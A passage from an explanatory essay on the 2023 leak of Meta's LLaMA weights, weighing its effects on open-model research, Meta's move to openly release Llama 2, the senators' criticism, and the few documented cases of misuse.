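A team that qualified for access could still have used the torrent because it was quicker. There is fairly good but indirect evidence that Taori and colleagues got the LLaMA weights for Alpaca from Meta. They thanked Meta's researchers for "training and releasing" the models and asked the company for guidance on publishing Alpaca's weights. People who had taken the files from 4chan would have had less reason to draw Meta's attention to their work.

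Most of the highest-scoring derivatives came from groups that could have applied to Meta for access. Vicuna 33B did best on MT-Bench, WizardLM 30B did well at coding, and Meta's own researchers extended the context window to 32,768 tokens. kaiokendev independently found the same method, but Meta's team would have published it anyway. The leak therefore probably did little to raise the top scores of LLaMA derivatives in 2023.

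The leak had much more effect on who could use the models. Vicuna's first delta and Guanaco's adapters were useless without the base weights. llama.cpp needed the weights too, and most people who ran it on a laptop in March 2023 probably didn't have Meta's approval. If shawwn was right that thousands used his copy, that copy alone may have reached about as many people as Meta had approved.

### How long the leak mattered

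The leak mattered longest for the largest model. Open substitutes for the three smaller sizes appeared within about 15 weeks, but the 65B model had no good one until Meta released Llama 2 70B on 18 July, nearly 20 weeks after the leak.

Developers then moved to Llama 2 quickly because it was better and they could legally share what they built. Vicuna 1.5, for example, came with Llama 2's licence. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the week after the release, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). It had cited roughly 100,000 for the first LLaMA over nearly five months.

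### Did the leak lead to Llama 2's open release?

The leak would have had a longer effect if it was the reason Meta released Llama 2 openly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave some support to that view in an account reported by Goldman (2024) in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. LeCun said the demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to him, Mark Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to make it open. The leaders then held weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. LeCun says Zuckerberg made the final decision.

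But open models already had support inside Meta. Zuckerberg has long promoted open-source technology, according to Goldman. According to The New York Times, LeCun had always argued that making the code public would attract outside developers and speed up Meta's progress. The Paris team that built LLaMA had wanted to release it openly from the start. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, and chief legal officer Jennifer Newstead warned that an open approach could attract regulators. LeCun also blamed the application form on the reaction to Galactica, a scientific language model that Meta had withdrawn in November 2022 after three days of criticism.

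The leak probably weakened the internal opposition, because much of what the opponents feared had already happened and Meta had come through it. But it also gave them a new argument when the senators wrote to Zuckerberg in June. The leak may have brought the open release forward or made it easier, though Meta might well have released an open model before long without it. Other suppliers of open models were also emerging. Mistral, which former Meta researchers had helped found, had released several well-received open models by April 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

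Llama 2's terms were much looser than LLaMA's but still had limits. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a clause aimed mainly at Meta's largest rivals. Users lost their licence if they sued Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringed their intellectual property. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reports that Meta's policy also limited illegal uses and attempts to harass, mislead or defraud people. Before release, Meta had asked people inside and outside the company to attack the model with hostile prompts, and it used the results to tune the model. It had published no such testing for LLaMA 1.

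### The leak as a failure of control

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made the fullest case against Meta in their U.S. Senate letter (2023) of 6 June. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and had apparently not assessed the consequences. A company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but it can't recall copies they have downloaded.

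This argument holds whether or not LLaMA proved dangerous, because Meta gated access to keep the weights from being available to everyone, and they leaked within a week. The senators asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or in a restricted environment it controlled. Either would have made a leak less likely, but researchers would then have needed Meta's help to quantize the weights or fine-tune them in new ways.

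The leak also left law-abiding people at a disadvantage. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Stanford, for example, held back Alpaca's weights while it waited for Meta's guidance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned about undiscovered abilities, and wrote that each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to find a dangerous one that its developer had missed.

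Some of the senators' evidence was weaker than their argument. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT refused, but a fraudster can easily write such a note without help. They also said that LLaMA stood out from earlier public models for its size, although BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, had been available since 2022. Their concern about LLaMA's sophistication was better founded, because it was more capable than BLOOM.

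Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, but told employees that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". When it released Llama 2 in July, Meta (2023) published a statement supporting its open approach, signed by company executives, academics and investors. The statement did not answer the senators' questions about vetting and safeguards.

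### The leak as a gain for research and competition

Supporters of open models thought that wider access would help people find more flaws and more uses. Di Ferrante called open systems a net good because they kept OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only suppliers of complex models. The senators accepted part of this argument, writing that access to a full model allows research that is harder with a closed one, and that concentrating the technology in a few companies could stifle competition.

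llama.cpp is the best evidence for a gain from the leak. Its developer might have written it for another open model later, but LLaMA gave the program a model that people wanted to run, and the leak gave it a large number of users who could test it on their own machines. The same software now runs many other companies' models.

The leak's direct benefit to competition was smaller. LeCun mentioned law firms that wanted to train their own models and health companies that needed control of their data. Such firms could not lawfully have used LLaMA 1 in their businesses, whether it came from Meta or a torrent, so they needed Llama 2 or one of the independent models.

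Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research group EleutherAI, warned that the leak could make research harder. She told The Verge that companies would become less willing to share models if people ignored the conditions of access. Meta instead shared its next model more widely. The leak's effect on other companies is harder to judge, since OpenAI and Google were already keeping their strongest models closed.

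### The leak as a small added risk

Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not think releasing it was an unacceptable risk. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones. After Falcon-40B came out, he argued that LLaMA's release had little effect on the rate of progress or the spread of such models.

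Manning's argument is stronger over a year than over the first three months. Falcon came out after Alpaca, Vicuna and llama.cpp, and it scored eight points below LLaMA 65B on MMLU. By the end of July, however, anyone could legally get a model of this kind.

"Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote about the leak in March. In June, Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, responded to similar concerns by saying that spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages. He had an interest in the debate because his company, Together, led the RedPajama project.

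Prakash was probably right about bulk spam. Lin and colleagues later measured a 13B model running at 30 tokens per second on a laptop. At that speed, a 300-token email takes ten seconds, so one laptop could write about 8,600 a day, while a simple template can produce millions. But his argument applies less to the personalized messages that worried Ladish. A human needs several minutes to write a convincing message to a particular person, so even a slow model could save a fraudster a lot of work, provided the extra replies were worth the trouble.

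shawwn also thought that misuse would be rare, because using a language model to do harm takes talent, dedication and time. Yet he could imagine a program that telephoned elderly people all day and tricked them into revealing their bank details. LLaMA 1 would have needed speech software and considerable tuning for that, and its derivatives were unreliable at tasks with many steps.

### Documented misuse

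The known cases are few and mostly minor:

- People used LLaMA to generate Tinder profiles and automate conversations with matches, according to a Vice report that the senators cited. This deceived the people on the other end, but it was a long way from organized crime.
- Stanford researchers showed that LLaMA could easily produce racist material, according to The New York Times. This was a demonstration of what the model could do, not a case of somebody using it to cause harm.
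- In November 2024, Reuters reported that China's army had built AI applications for military use on an early version of Llama, according to Goldman. She does not say which version. If it was Llama 2, the case has nothing to do with the leak.

The senators also cited Stanford's withdrawal of the Alpaca demo, but Stanford withdrew it because of hosting costs and inadequate filters, so the withdrawal is not a documented case of misuse either.

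In the week of the leak, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who study claims about AI, wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time but there didn't seem to be any documented cases. They excluded student cheating and websites filled with AI-written spam, which they did not consider malicious, so their observation is less reassuring to anyone who would count those uses.

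The short list is also weak evidence that little misuse happened. LLaMA runs offline, so no company has a record of the requests, and its text carries no reliable mark of its origin. In March 2023, The Decoder asked whether anyone would be able to detect misuse of the leaked model. A fraud victim would not usually know whether a message came from a person, ChatGPT or a LLaMA derivative. ChatGPT had already helped people write phishing messages and malware, according to a Europol report that the senators cited, so even a confirmed rise in AI-written fraud would not show that the leak had caused it.

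### Meta's release policy since then

Nick Clegg, who was Meta's president of global affairs, later said of the attempt to keep LLaMA restricted that "it felt a bit like Swiss cheese." Meta did not try to restrict its next models in the same way. People still had to give their contact details to download Llama 2 from Meta's Hugging Face page, but they no longer had to be researchers. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and the audience for the leaked files was tiny by comparison. Meta continued to offer downloadable weights under its own licences through Llama 4 in April 2025.

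As the models improved, some people who had accepted the early releases became less comfortable with later ones. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not oppose open language models but thought it inappropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions."

Meta's commitment to open weights also weakened, at least for a time. In June 2025, executives in its AI division discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using competitors' closed models, according to two people quoted by The Spokesman-Review. A spokesperson said that Meta remained fully committed to Llama. In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with Muse Spark and did not release the new model's weights. It released open weights again with the smaller Muse Glimmer in August and the much larger Muse Spark Open in October. Meta now decides model by model whether to publish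 the weights, and it has apparently not returned to its original LLaMA policy of sending them only to approved researchers.
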